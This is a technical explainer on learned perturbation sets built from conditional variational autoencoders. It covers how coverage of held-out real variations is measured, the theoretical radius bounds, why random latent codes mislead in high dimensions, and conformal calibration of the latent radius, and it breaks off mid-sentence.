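# Measuring how well learned perturbation sets cover held-out real variations

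## Learned perturbation sets and what it means to cover a variation

In machine learning, a perturbation set is the collection of altered versions of an input that count as equivalent to the original. A photograph of a frog still shows a frog in fog, and a sentence usually keeps its meaning when someone rewords it. Researchers test and train classifiers by searching the set for the member on which a classifier does worst, or by trying to prove that the classifier gives the same answer on every member. Both methods need a set defined precisely enough to search. Sometimes a formula can define it. Where no formula exists, the outputs of a trained generator can serve as the set. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) sets out this approach and ways to measure how well the outputs match real variations.

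### Variations without a formula

A perturbation set defined by a formula is usually a norm ball, the set of all images whose difference from the original x has at most a certain size. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a difference is the largest change to any single pixel, so checking whether an image is in the ball takes one subtraction per pixel. The ball covers the perturbations it describes by definition, so there is no need to test its coverage of them.

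Fog changes most of the pixels in a photograph by a large amount. As locuslab, the research group behind the paper, argues in a companion post, a norm ball small enough to exclude nonsense also excludes the foggy photograph, and a ball large enough to include it also includes images that no weather could produce. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, point out how hard it would be to write a simple expression for all the snowy versions of a street sign. Indoor lighting is difficult to describe because its effect depends on the room. Murmann, Gharbi and colleagues (2019), in *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild*, lit their scenes by bouncing a flash off walls and ceilings, so the same flash setting changed different photographs in different ways, depending on the shape and materials of each room.

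The simplest rewordings replace words with synonyms, and listing the permitted synonyms for each word gives a well-defined set of combinations. But word-for-word substitution cannot produce a rewording that moves, adds and drops words, such as changing "The committee rejected the plan" to "The plan did not get past the committee."

A program can generate a variation that has no formula. For example, the fog in the best-known collection of corrupted images comes from code by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. The code uses the diamond-square algorithm to generate a new random, cloud-like texture for each image. It can produce any number of foggy images, but it gives no easy way to test whether another image belongs to the set it can produce, or to search that set for a classifier's worst case.

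Wong and Kolter start instead from perturbed pairs (x, x̃), where x is an original input and x̃ is a real variation of it, and they train a generator to turn x into x̃. They need only the collected pairs and assume nothing about the type of variation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes using style transfer methods to learn from two separate collections, such as street signs in sun and street signs in snow. But if nobody has matched the collections image by image, there is no known x̃ against which to check the generator's output for a given x, so the coverage test still needs pairs.

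### From a ball of codes to a set of images

The generator is one part of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). Sohn, Yan and Lee designed the CVAE in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models* (2015) for problems in which one input has many acceptable outputs. In one experiment, the input was a quarter of a handwritten digit and the output was the rest of the digit.

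A CVAE consists of three networks:

- The prior network takes x alone. It returns a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each dimension of the latent space, a space of numerical codes.
- The encoder takes both x and x̃ and returns its own mean and standard deviation, μ(x, x̃) and σ(x, x̃). These describe which codes correspond to this particular variation.
- The decoder g takes x and a code z and outputs an image g(z, x).

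Training raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the real variation:

log p(x̃ | x) ≥ E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(q(z | x, x̃) ‖ p(z | x))

Here q is the encoder's normal distribution over codes, p(z | x) is the prior network's, and the expectation over codes drawn from q is the reconstruction term. Wong and Kolter treat the decoder's output as the mean of a normal distribution with identity covariance, so this term is a constant minus half the expected squared error between g(z, x) and x̃. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior's. For normal distributions it includes half the squared distance between their means, in units of σ(x), so penalising it keeps the codes of real variations near μ(x).

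As Sohn and colleagues noted in 2015, the decoder is trained on codes that the encoder computes with access to x̃, but in use x̃ is unavailable and the codes come from the prior network. Reproducing an image from a code that already describes it is easier, so a low training error alone does not show that codes near the prior mean will produce the variation.

The learned perturbation set keeps the prior network and the decoder and restricts the codes:

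S(x) = {g(z, x) : z = u·σ(x) + μ(x), ‖u‖ ≤ ε}

The vector u has one entry per latent dimension, the multiplication is entry by entry, and ‖u‖ is Euclidean length. The codes z that meet the condition form the latent ball of radius ε. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, with prior mean (1, 0) and standard deviations (0.5, 2). The code (2, 2) lies two standard deviations from the mean in the first dimension and one in the second, so u = (2, 1), which has length √5, about 2.24. The code is therefore inside the latent ball of radius 3 but outside the one of radius 2.

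The unit of length is the prior's standard deviation, so the same ε can mean different things for different inputs and generators, as Wu and colleagues remark. For example, we can't tell whether a radius of 11 is large or small without knowing the generator.

Researchers already use such sets in formal verification. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a benchmark in which the variation is a shear of a digit. Verification tools must certify that a classifier is right on every image a generator produces from a ball around the prior mean. Wu and colleagues, who use the same construction, concede that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. The proof does not apply to a real sheared digit that has no counterpart in S(x).

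### Two properties, and the two numbers in coverage

Wong and Kolter define two properties for a perturbed pair. A set has the *necessary subset* property at approximation error δ if some member of S(x) lies within δ of x̃, under a distance d such as mean squared error. Checking this means looking for the best code in the ball:

min d(g(u·σ(x) + μ(x), x), x̃) over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ ε

The *sufficient likelihood* property holds at a given level if the likelihood of x̃ under the decoder's output distribution, averaged over codes drawn at random from the prior cut off at radius ε, reaches that level. This discourages sets that contain too much, since a set full of irrelevant images gives any real variation a low average likelihood.

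Coverage is a question about the necessary subset property, because an attack or a proof reaches x̃ through a single suitable code, however rare that code is. The companion post has a small demonstration with twelve corrupted versions of one frog. In a ball of radius 11, the best codes came within 0.002 mean squared error of the corrupted frogs, while random codes averaged 0.017. Most random codes give some other corruption than the one in question, so the average is bound to be worse. (The group trained the generator on those same twelve images, so the numbers illustrate the two measures and are no evidence about unseen pairs.)

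Coverage is the share of held-out pairs for which some code in the latent ball reproduces x̃ within the tolerance δ. Held-out pairs are not used to train the generator. They include validation pairs, which are used to set the radius, and test pairs, which are used to check it. Coverage depends on both ε and δ, and increasing either one never lowers it.

A set can therefore get a perfect coverage score without describing the variation. As ε grows without limit, S(x) becomes everything the decoder can output for x. The extreme case in locuslab's post is a set that contains every possible image, which has zero approximation error on every pair but describes nothing. (A larger ball can give full coverage only if the decoder is flexible, since a decoder that ignores its code gains nothing from it.) A loose tolerance can also make the test meaningless by itself. If pixel values run from 0 to 1,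 mean squared error cannot exceed 1, so a tolerance of 1 accepts any image. Much smaller tolerances can also be too loose, because a generator that returns the clean photograph unchanged will pass once δ exceeds the distance between x and x̃. A tolerance that is demanding for thick fog may thus be meaningless for a slight change of brightness, so it is worth comparing δ with d(x, x̃) before interpreting a coverage figure.

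If a pair is covered, the set contains an image close to x̃, but a classifier that labels that image correctly could still mislabel x̃.

Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained CVAE has both properties, and their proof of the necessary subset property shows why the radius and tolerance must be stated together. Suppose the encoder's codes for some pair give an expected squared error of at most D. Suppose also that a ball around the encoder's mean, with radius r in the encoder's own standard deviations, holds a share p of the encoder's probability. At least one code in the ball must have squared error no greater than D/p, because otherwise the average over all codes would exceed D. By the triangle inequality, this code is within B·r + √(ΣKᵢ) of the prior mean, where B bounds the ratio of the encoder's standard deviations to the prior's and Kᵢ/2 bounds the KL divergence in dimension i. This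 distance is the theorem's radius, and D/p is its tolerance on squared error.

The bounds are useful only when D and the Kᵢ are small. Training reduces both on the training pairs, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they stay small on photographs outside the training data. Checking this requires measurements on held-out pairs.

### Three image settings

Wong and Kolter ran their experiments on three datasets, which differ in how much anyone knows about the true perturbation set.

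MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Wong and Kolter used 60,000 for training, with 1,000 of those set aside for validation, and 10,000 for testing. They perturbed the digits in two ways. One adds ℓ∞ noise that changes each pixel by at most 0.3. The other rotates the digit by up to 45 degrees in either direction, scales it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and places it at random in a 42 × 42 image. Both have exact definitions, so a learned set can only be worse than the formula. Wong and Kolter used them to get a baseline with a known right answer and an unlimited supply of pairs of original and perturbed images.

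CIFAR-10 consists of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply 15 corruptions for it, each at five levels of severity. Wong and Kolter left out the three noise corruptions, which resemble norm-ball noise, and kept the other 12 at the highest severity: four blurs (defocus, glass, motion, zoom), three kinds of weather (snow, frost, fog) and five digital effects (brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). The 50,000 training photographs yield 600,000 pairs, and the 10,000 test photographs yield 120,000. For validation, they set aside one in fifty of the training photographs with all their corrupted versions, or 12,000 pairs, so that no photograph appears in both training and validation under different corruptions.

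The Multi-Illumination dataset is the only one of the three in which a camera recorded the variation. Murmann and colleagues photographed 1,016 indoor scenes, in 95 rooms across 12 buildings, each under the same 25 flash directions. Wong and Kolter held out 25 scenes for validation and used the 30 test scenes that came with the dataset. No lighting counts as unperturbed, so they trained on random pairs of lightings of the same scene, with x as the first photograph in each pair. The 30 test scenes yield 18,000 ordered pairs of different lightings, but these pairs are far from independent because all pairs from one scene share the same room and objects.

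### Two senses of "never saw"

In all three settings, the held-out pairs are new inputs under familiar kinds of variation. In CIFAR-10, for example, the test photographs and their fog patterns are new, but the generator trained on about 49,000 foggy photographs and as many examples of each of the other eleven corruptions. Coverage on these pairs measures whether the generator can apply a familiar kind of variation to a new input.

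A new kind of variation is a much harder case, and closer to what Hendrycks and Dietterich built their benchmark for. They wanted to test classifiers on corruptions absent from training, and they discouraged training on the benchmark's own corruptions. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that they use the data differently. They kept three extra corruptions (Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) out of training, but they used these to measure classifier accuracy and did not check whether S(x) contains anything close to them. High accuracy would not show that it does, because a classifier trained on the learned set may classify spattered images correctly even if no code in the ball produces spatter.

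The two senses are not always easy to separate. Fog at severity two is a familiar kind of variation at an unfamiliar strength, and Gaussian blur is much more like defocus blur than spatter is like anything in the training data. A coverage figure for "unseen variations" therefore needs a description of what was new about them.

Wong and Kolter found that the encoder of the CIFAR-10 generator places each corruption in its own range of distances from the prior mean. At ε = 5, the ball contains all the defocus blur but excludes the fog. A frog and its blurred copy are therefore a pair inside the ball, while the same frog and its foggy copy are a pair outside it, even though one decoder can produce both. At ε = 28, the radius Wong and Kolter chose, the foggy frog is inside as well. A pair counts as outside here because of where the encoder places it. Some other code within radius 5 might still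 decode to a passable foggy frog, but finding it would require searching the ball.

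## Estimating a pair's latent distance with the encoder

Ideally, we would know the smallest radius at which the latent ball contains a code for a given foggy frog. Finding that radius takes a search through hundreds of dimensions for each pair. The encoder gives a much cheaper estimate, because training has taught it to turn a photograph and its variation into codes from which the decoder can rebuild the variation. The distance from the prior mean to the centre of those codes is the pair's encoder norm:

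‖(μ(x, x̃) − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the encoder on the pair (x, x̃) and keep its mean, μ(x, x̃).
2. Run the prior network on x alone, and subtract its mean μ(x) from the encoder's.
3. Divide each entry of the difference by the matching entry of σ(x).
4. Take the Euclidean length of the result.

The two-dimensional prior from the previous section has mean (1, 0) and standard deviations (0.5, 2). Suppose the encoder maps a foggy version of the photograph to (2.5, −1) and a blurred version to (1, 4). The foggy version differs from the prior mean by (1.5, −1). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (3, −0.5), so its encoder norm is √9.25, or about 3.04. The blurred version differs by (0, 4), which becomes (0, 2) after the division, so its encoder norm is 2. The blurred version is therefore closer to the prior mean in the prior's units, even though its raw distance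 is more than twice as large (4 against 1.8).

This calculation doesn't use the decoder, so an encoder norm of 3.04 doesn't show that a ball of radius 4 covers the foggy photograph. Checking coverage requires decoding the latent code and comparing the output with x̃.

### The theorem behind the estimate

Theorem 1 of Wong and Kolter is the main theoretical reason to expect a good code at a moderate distance. The previous section outlined the argument, and the details matter for comparing the theorem with measurements. The theorem assumes that, for the pair in question, training has reached two thresholds:

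E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] ≥ R  and  KL ≤ ½ ΣKᵢ

Kᵢ and D have the same meaning as in the previous section, and for an image with m pixel values D = −2R − m log(2π). Now choose a share of probability q (the previous section wrote p), and let r be the radius of the ball that holds this share of a standard normal distribution in k dimensions. Then some code z satisfies both

‖(z − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖ ≤ ε = Br + √ΣKᵢ  and  ‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ D/q

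The error bound comes from an averaging lemma, similar to Markov's inequality, in the previous section. With q = 0.5, the lemma gives a code whose error is at most twice the average.

The radius adds up two distances, from the prior mean to the encoder's mean and from there to the code, and the KL divergence controls both. For two normal distributions, dimension i contributes

2·KLᵢ = uᵢ² + (ρᵢ − 1 − ln ρᵢ)

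where uᵢ is the i-th entry of the vector whose length is the encoder norm, and ρᵢ is the encoder's variance divided by the prior's. The bracket is never negative, so uᵢ² ≤ Kᵢ, and the encoder norm is at most √ΣKᵢ. The code is at most r encoder standard deviations from the encoder's mean, and converting this distance to the prior's units multiplies it by at most the largest √ρᵢ. A limit on the KL divergence also limits ρᵢ, because ρᵢ − ln ρᵢ can't exceed Kᵢ + 1. The constant B is the largest value of √ρᵢ that this condition allows in any dimension.

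(The appendix of the paper drops the ½ from the assumption on the KL divergence. With the usual definition of the divergence the ½ is needed, and leaving it out makes √ΣKᵢ too small by a factor of √2.)

The constant B can be very loose. Suppose that for the foggy photograph above the encoder's standard deviations are (0.25, 1.5), which are 0.5 and 0.75 times the prior's. The KL divergence is then about 5.0, and √ΣKᵢ is 3.17, just above the encoder norm of 3.04. But Kᵢ is so large in the first dimension that the condition on ρᵢ would allow a ratio of standard deviations as high as 3.6, so B is 3.6. For q = 0.5 in two dimensions, r is 1.18, and the theorem's radius is about 7.4. Using the encoder norm and the larger of the two actual ratios gives 3.04 + 0.75 × 1.18, or about 3.9. Running the encoder on a pair gives these ratios, so anyone who has done so can use them in place of B.

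The proof doesn't guarantee that D and the Kᵢ are small for a held-out pair. Checking whether they are requires running the networks on that pair, which already gives its encoder norm, so the theorem can't replace the measurement.

### The bound against the measurements

Wong and Kolter publish average test-set values of the KL divergence and the reconstruction error, which are enough to estimate what the theorem guarantees. In the table below, the rows for r, √ΣKᵢ, the two bounds and the guaranteed error are calculations from these averages, not reported figures. All the calculations use q = 0.5, and errors are per pixel value.

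| | CIFAR-10 corruptions | Multi-Illumination | MNIST rotation, scaling and placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent dimensions | about 500 | 256 | 128 |
| Mean KL divergence | 69.3 | 65.8 | 22.2 |
| r | 22.4 | 16.0 | 11.3 |
| √ΣKᵢ at the mean KL | 11.8 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| Bound if B were 1 | 34 | 27 | 18 |
| Bound with the smallest B possible | 43 | 36 | 23 |
| Measured radius | 28 | 17 | 14 |
| Guaranteed squared error, D/q | 0.0011 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
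| Squared error at the encoder's mean | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.29 |

The measured radius is the largest encoder norm among the validation pairs, a rule that the next section examines. Even with B = 1, which gives the smallest bound, the bound exceeds this radius in all three settings. But B equals 1 only when the KL divergence is zero. For a given mean KL, B is smallest when the divergence is spread equally across dimensions. On CIFAR-10 this minimum is 1.39, which raises the bound from 34 to 43.

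These bounds are for a pair with average KL divergence, but the measured radius comes from the most distant pair, for which the gap is wider. √ΣKᵢ is at least the pair's encoder norm and B is at least 1, so the theorem's radius is at least r plus the encoder norm. On CIFAR-10, the most distant validation pair has an encoder norm of 28, so its bound is at least 50.

Most of the excess comes from r, which depends on the number of latent dimensions and hardly at all on how good the generator is. With 500 dimensions, the bound would be 22 even if the KL divergence were zero. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.01 only reduces r from 22.4 to about 20.7, and it makes the guaranteed error fifty times larger.

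The measured radius is smaller than the theorem's partly because the encoder's code is less accurate, so the theorem's radius is not just a worse estimate of the same thing. On CIFAR-10, the theorem guarantees a code with an average squared error of 0.0011, while the encoder's mean, pulled back to the surface of the ball if it falls outside, has an error of 0.005. The other two settings show the same pattern.

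The mean of the encoder's distribution is a worse code than a random draw from it. On CIFAR-10, a random draw has an average error of 0.00057, nearly nine times lower than the error at the mean. This is probably because the decoder trains on random draws, which lie far from the mean in a high-dimensional space.

The published averages allow a rough check. The encoder norms on CIFAR-10 have a mean of 6.53 and a standard deviation of 5.22, so the average squared norm is about 70. By the formula for the KL divergence, this contributes 35 of the divergence's 69.3 units. The other 34 must come from differences in spread. Shared among 500 dimensions, they imply that the encoder's variances average at least about 56% of the prior's. The average squared distance between a draw and the encoder's mean is then at least 280 in the prior's units, or a distance of about 17. For comparison, half of the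 encoder norms are below 3.9. The encoder norm ignores this spread, so it gives the position of a code unlike any that the decoder was trained on.

### Why a smaller radius might do

For any tolerance δ, each pair has a smallest radius at which the latent ball contains a code that decodes to within δ of x̃, if such a code exists. If the encoder's mean is such a code, the encoder norm is an upper bound on this radius. If it isn't, the encoder norm doesn't bound the radius in either direction, because the nearest such code could be closer or farther away.

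Even when the encoder's mean is good enough, training does not make the encoder find the closest suitable code. The tolerance δ does not appear in the training objective, which weighs reconstruction error against KL divergence at a fixed rate. On CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter gave the KL term a weight of only 0.01. Moving the encoder's mean from a distance of 4 to a distance of 10 adds ½(100 − 16) = 42 to the KL divergence, but only 0.42 to the weighted objective. Lowering the mean squared error over an image's 3,072 pixel values by less than 0.0003 offsets that increase. With a tolerance of 0.005, hardly anyone would care about such a small improvement, but the move would more than double the pair's encoder norm.

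The encoder may also fail to find the code that is best under its own objective. A single network handles every pair, and the settings that work best overall can be poor for a particular pair. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) measured the resulting loss for ordinary variational autoencoders. It computed the lower bound on the log-likelihood with the encoder's output, then again after optimising the mean and variance separately for each image. The difference between the two bounds is the amortization gap. The difference between the optimised bound and the estimated log-likelihood is the approximation gap, which arises because a normal distribution has the wrong shape.

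On MNIST both gaps were small, at 1.3 nats (units of natural-log likelihood) for amortization and 1.4 for approximation. On CIFAR-10, with each colour value reduced to on or off, the amortization gap was 37.5 nats and the approximation gap was 14.8. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 100 training images, because optimising every image separately takes a lot of computation.

In another experiment, Cremer and colleagues trained an autoencoder on MNIST, discarded the encoder and fitted a new one, without hidden layers, to the unchanged decoder. The amortization gap was then 43.2 nats, while the approximation gap was 1.9 nats. Because the decoder was the same, the good codes for each digit had not changed, but the new encoder failed to find them. An encoder norm therefore partly reflects the quality of the encoder, and two encoders can assign different norms to the same pair under the same decoder.

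These results can't be used to correct the radius. Cremer and colleagues measured likelihood rather than distance, and their models had no input photograph x. Their gap also includes error from a poor fit in the spread of the codes, as well as from a misplaced mean. Nor does the gap show whether the encoder placed a pair too close to the prior mean or too far from it, and either can happen. When the pair is too close, the encoder norm is misleadingly small and the decoded image is wrong.

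The encoder may also have overfitted, which is a further problem for held-out pairs. Cremer and colleagues tracked the gaps during training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and the encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every model they tried. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on training images. On validation images, however, it did much worse than a model with a more flexible distribution over codes, although the two models fitted the validation data about equally well. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) therefore recommends limiting the encoder's capacity. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) treats the encoder's loss on test data as a separate source of error from overfitting in the generator. In a coverage test, then, a held-out pair may have a large encoder norm or a badly decoded mean even though the ball contains a good code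 for it.

Recent work still treats encoder error as an open problem. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) adds a third gap, the optimization gap, which arises when training stops before the encoder is as good as its architecture allows. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies a model that encodes a set of n observed points. Its amortization gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the encoder averages its features of the points, and about as fast as 1/n² if it also pools products of features. According to *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026), the decoder adapts to a limited encoder during training, so a better encoder added afterwards can't undo all the damage.

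The obvious remedy is to start from the encoder's output and improve it for each case. *ELPAC* (2026), a model that infers how far each subject has moved through a progression, does this with fifty optimisation steps per subject. These steps improved its staging of held-out subjects by 13.0% on synthetic data and 13.6% on a real cohort, without labels or retraining. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) avoids the extra steps by using a second network to adapt the encoder to each input. Neither result concerns perturbation sets, but the per-case approach carries over easily. Wong and Kolter already refine the code by gradient search to reduce its error within a fixed ball. Estimating the smallest radius instead requires a search that shortens u while keeping the decoded image within δ of x̃.

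### Where random codes fall

Drawing codes at random from the latent ball, without using the encoder, does not work as a test of coverage because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

When u is drawn from a standard normal distribution in k dimensions, its squared length is a sum of k squares that average 1 each, so it is close to k. The length is then close to √k, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large k is. In 500 dimensions, nearly every draw has a length between 20 and 25, with an average near 22. The encoder norms of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, with a median of 3.9 and three quarters of them below 10.2. The encoder norms are also too small for the lighting changes, where the median is 7.35 but draws in the 256-dimensional latent space have lengths near 16.

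A random code at distance 22 doesn't necessarily decode to a more extreme corruption than fog, even though the encoder places fog at a much shorter distance. Suppose only 20 of the 500 dimensions affected the image. A random draw would typically have a length of about 4.5 in those 20 dimensions and about 22 in the 480 that don't affect the image. A dimension in which the encoder's output always matches the prior adds nothing to any encoder norm, but it adds 1 on average to the squared length of every random draw. (If this happens in all dimensions, it is called posterior collapse.) It is therefore misleading to treat the difference between a random code's length and an encoder norm as a difference in severity.

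Truncating the prior at radius 28, as Wong and Kolter do for CIFAR-10, changes almost nothing because hardly any draws fall outside that radius. Sampling uniformly from the ball puts the codes even farther from the center, because in 500 dimensions half the volume of a ball of radius 28 lies within 0.04 of its surface. With either method, practically no samples land in the part of the ball that contains half of the encoded corruptions.

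The same geometry affects randomized smoothing, in which a classifier votes over many noisy copies of an input. A clear majority proves that small changes to the input can't alter the result. Wong and Kolter applied the noise to latent codes. At a noise level of 3.19, the method could in principle certify a radius of 10.2, but it certified no image at that radius. They suggest this may be because the random samples have a length of about 23, near the boundary of the ball. But 23 is roughly the length of noise with standard deviation 1. If they applied the noise as their pseudocode specifies, its length at level 3.19 would be about 71, far outside the ball of radius 28. Consistent with this, accuracy on clean images fell from 93.8% at noise level 0.84, where the noise has a length of about 19, to 86.7% at level 3.19.

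A sampler could choose the length first, for example 3.9, and then pick a random direction. This puts codes at the right distance, but in 500 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of any particular corruption. If the encoder's mean for a blurred frog is at distance 3.9, a random code at the same distance is typically about 5.5 away from it, farther than the prior mean, which is 3.9 away. Testing whether the ball covers the blurred frog therefore requires a code chosen using the blurred frog, either by the encoder or by a search.

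## Setting the radius from held-out pairs

The simplest way to set the radius is to take the largest encoder norm among the validation pairs, as Wong and Kolter do. This gives the smallest latent ball that contains the encoder's mean for every pair, so the learned set includes the image that each mean decodes to. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that the ball can also contain unwanted perturbations. They accept this because they need the set for adversarial attacks, and they consider a set that is too large generally better for that purpose than one that is too small. If the ball leaves out thick fog, an attack can't find the foggy photographs that a classifier gets wrong, so the classifier looks safer than it is.

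That reasoning works less well for measuring coverage, where erring on the large side also means erring towards a flattering result.

### The published radii

On CIFAR-10, the maximum rule gives a radius of 28. On Multi-Illumination it gives 17 for images of 125 × 187 pixels, 25 for images twice as high and wide, and 21 for images four times as high and wide. The largest images probably have a smaller radius than the middle size because Wong and Kolter gave the KL term ten times as much weight when training on them.

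The radius also depends on which image serves as x. Wong and Kolter trained three CIFAR-10 generators on the same corruptions but paired the images differently, with these encoder norms:

| Images used as x and x̃ | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Largest norm | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph and a corrupted version | 2.69 | 3.85 | 10.16 | 26.61 | 28 |
| Any two versions, clean or corrupted | 7.81 | 10.95 | 14.48 | 31.30 | 34 |
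| Two corrupted versions | 7.93 | 10.82 | 13.46 | 29.57 | 28 |

The paper is inconsistent about where these norms come from. The table's caption describes them as validation-set statistics, but Wong and Kolter write in the text that the largest norms come from the test set. The numbers for the generator trained on two corrupted versions support the text. Its largest norm is 29.57 and its radius is 28, and the maximum rule could not have given 28 if a validation pair had a norm of 29.57. At least one test pair is therefore outside that generator's ball. For the generator that starts from clean photographs, every test pair has an encoder norm below the radius.

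Wong and Kolter use the quartiles 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 to grade attacks on classifiers. When an attack searched balls of these radii, their adversarially trained classifier kept accuracies of 72.1%, 66.1% and 55.6%, respectively. They did not use a percentile to set a radius with a target coverage. If the quartiles come from the test set, they couldn't have used the test pairs to check such a target, because three quarters of those pairs are within 10.2 by construction.

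### Calibrating to a chosen miss rate

The maximum norm depends on a single pair. Two of the generators in the table have a radius of 28, although their median norms are 3.85 and 10.82. The maximum also doesn't estimate a fixed quantity, since adding validation pairs can raise it but not lower it.

The alternative is to choose a miss rate α first, such as 5%, and then find a radius that meets it. Split conformal prediction, a general method for turning held-out measurements into a threshold, does this with a guarantee. It requires a score for each pair that is higher for pairs that are harder to include. The encoder norm can serve as the score for now.

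1. Train the generator without the validation pairs, then compute the scores s₁, …, sₙ of the n validation pairs.
2. Compute the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Sort the scores and use the k-th smallest as the threshold.

If a new pair is exchangeable with the validation pairs, its score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. Exchangeable means that all orderings of the n + 1 pairs are equally likely, as when someone shuffles a collection of pairs and sets the last one aside.

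To prove this, we rank the new pair's score together with the n validation scores, assuming no two are equal. Because every ordering is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest validation score, so the new score is at or below it exactly when at most k − 1 validation scores are smaller, which means its rank is k or lower. This happens with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up. Ties can only raise this probability, since a score equal to the threshold counts as inside.

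The proof does not depend on the distribution of the scores or the quality of the generator. A bad generator therefore has the same guarantee as a good one, but it may need a much larger threshold.

For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the rank is 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, rounded up to 951. A new pair then falls inside with probability 951/1,001, or just over 95%. Using the 950th score instead would give 94.9%.

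These probabilities are averages over possible validation sets, but each calibration uses only one. The resulting threshold includes a fixed share of all future pairs, which may be above or below 95%. If the pairs are independent and the scores have a continuous distribution, replacing each score with the share of the population below it gives n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The realized share is the k-th smallest of these, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. With n = 1,000 and k = 951, this is Beta(951, 50), which has a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points, and nine in ten validation sets give a share between about 93.8% and 96.1%.

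A stricter user can ask for a threshold that reaches the target with high confidence on the validation set in hand. With 1,000 independent pairs, being 95% confident of including at least 95% of new pairs requires using the 962nd score as the threshold instead of the 951st. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) gives a bound of this type for world models, which are learned simulators of an agent's surroundings. The method calibrates the radius of a ball of latent distributions, measured in KL divergence, and then keeps the radius fixed.

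The maximum rule is the special case k = n. A new score exceeds the largest of n exchangeable scores with probability at most 1/(n + 1), so the rule implicitly sets a miss rate. This is the lowest miss rate that n pairs can guarantee, because a lower one would require a score of rank n + 1, which does not exist.

### What to use as the score

When the score is the encoder norm, the encoder's mean for a new pair is guaranteed to lie in the ball with probability at least 1 − α. This does not guarantee that the decoder can reproduce the variation in that pair. Replacing the decoder with one that outputs a grey square for every code would change neither the radius nor the guarantee.

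*Contrastive Conformal Sets* (Alkhatib and Tay, 2026) calibrates a ball around an image's embedding to contain the embedding of an altered copy, and acknowledges that this coverage is certified "geometrically rather than semantically".

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reliability*, also calibrate in a latent space, but they then decode the result to find out how bad the output of a generative model, such as an image captioner, can plausibly be. They encode the model's outputs, fit a convex region to the codes and expand it until it contains the required share of calibration codes. The convex shape makes it practical to search the region for the worst output. They prove that the coverage carries over to the decoded outputs if the latent model recovers the distribution of outputs well. That may be a fair assumption for their purpose, but it is what a coverage test is meant to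 check.

Calibrating the reconstruction error does involve the decoder. The radius stays fixed, say at 28, and each pair's score is the smallest error that a search finds inside the ball. The k-th smallest score becomes the tolerance δ. With probability at least 1 − α, some code in the ball reproduces a new x̃ within δ. This guarantee applies to images, but δ may be so large that even the clean photograph is within δ of x̃.

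Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Calibrated Multiple-Output Quantile Regression with Representation Learning*, calibrated a distance of this kind for a CVAE. Their outputs are short lists of numbers rather than images. In one dataset, for example, the input describes a house and the output is its price and latitude. They encoded the outputs in a three-dimensional latent space, fitted a region to the codes and decoded a grid of points from it. The score of a calibration pair is the distance from its true output to the nearest decoded point. If the decoded points alone cover too little, the final set consists of everything within the k-th smallest of these distances of a decoded point. (A separate procedure shrinks the set if it starts out too large.)

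Feldman and colleagues divided each dataset into 38.4% for training, 25.6% for calibration, 16% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. With a target of 90%, coverage on six real datasets was between 89.9% and 90.2%. Calibrating on the training data instead lowered coverage to between 87.7% and 88.5%, because a model fits its training data better than new data. For a competing method that fits a convex region directly to the outputs, the same mistake lowered coverage to 75.6% on the house data.

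With proper calibration, the competing method also reached about 90% coverage, so the two methods differ in the size of their regions. On one medical expenses dataset, the CVAE regions had an average area of 189 grid cells, compared with 409 for the convex ones. On artificial data with four-dimensional outputs, the convex regions were up to 440 times as large.

A grid is impossible in the 500 latent dimensions of the CIFAR-10 generator, since even two points per dimension would give 2⁵⁰⁰ codes, but codes can be sampled at random instead. *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* (2026) scores an output by its distance to the nearest of several samples from a generator, and analyses the case where the generator's outputs form well-separated clusters. If there are enough samples to land in the right cluster as often as the target coverage requires, the calibrated distance is at most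 the diameter of a cluster. With too few, it is at least the gap between clusters. The coverage guarantee holds in both cases, but too few samples can make the calibrated distance too large to be useful.

The score that matches the definition of coverage is the pair's smallest radius at a fixed tolerance δ:

R(x, x̃) = min ‖u‖ over all u with d(g(u·σ(x) + μ(x), x), x̃) ≤ δ

If no code at any distance meets the tolerance, R is infinite. A latent ball of radius ε covers a pair exactly when R ≤ ε, so calibrating R directly sets the radius for a target coverage. But nobody can compute R exactly for a neural network. A search only finds some code that meets the tolerance, and its distance R̂ may be larger than R.

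The guarantee survives this, for the following reasons:

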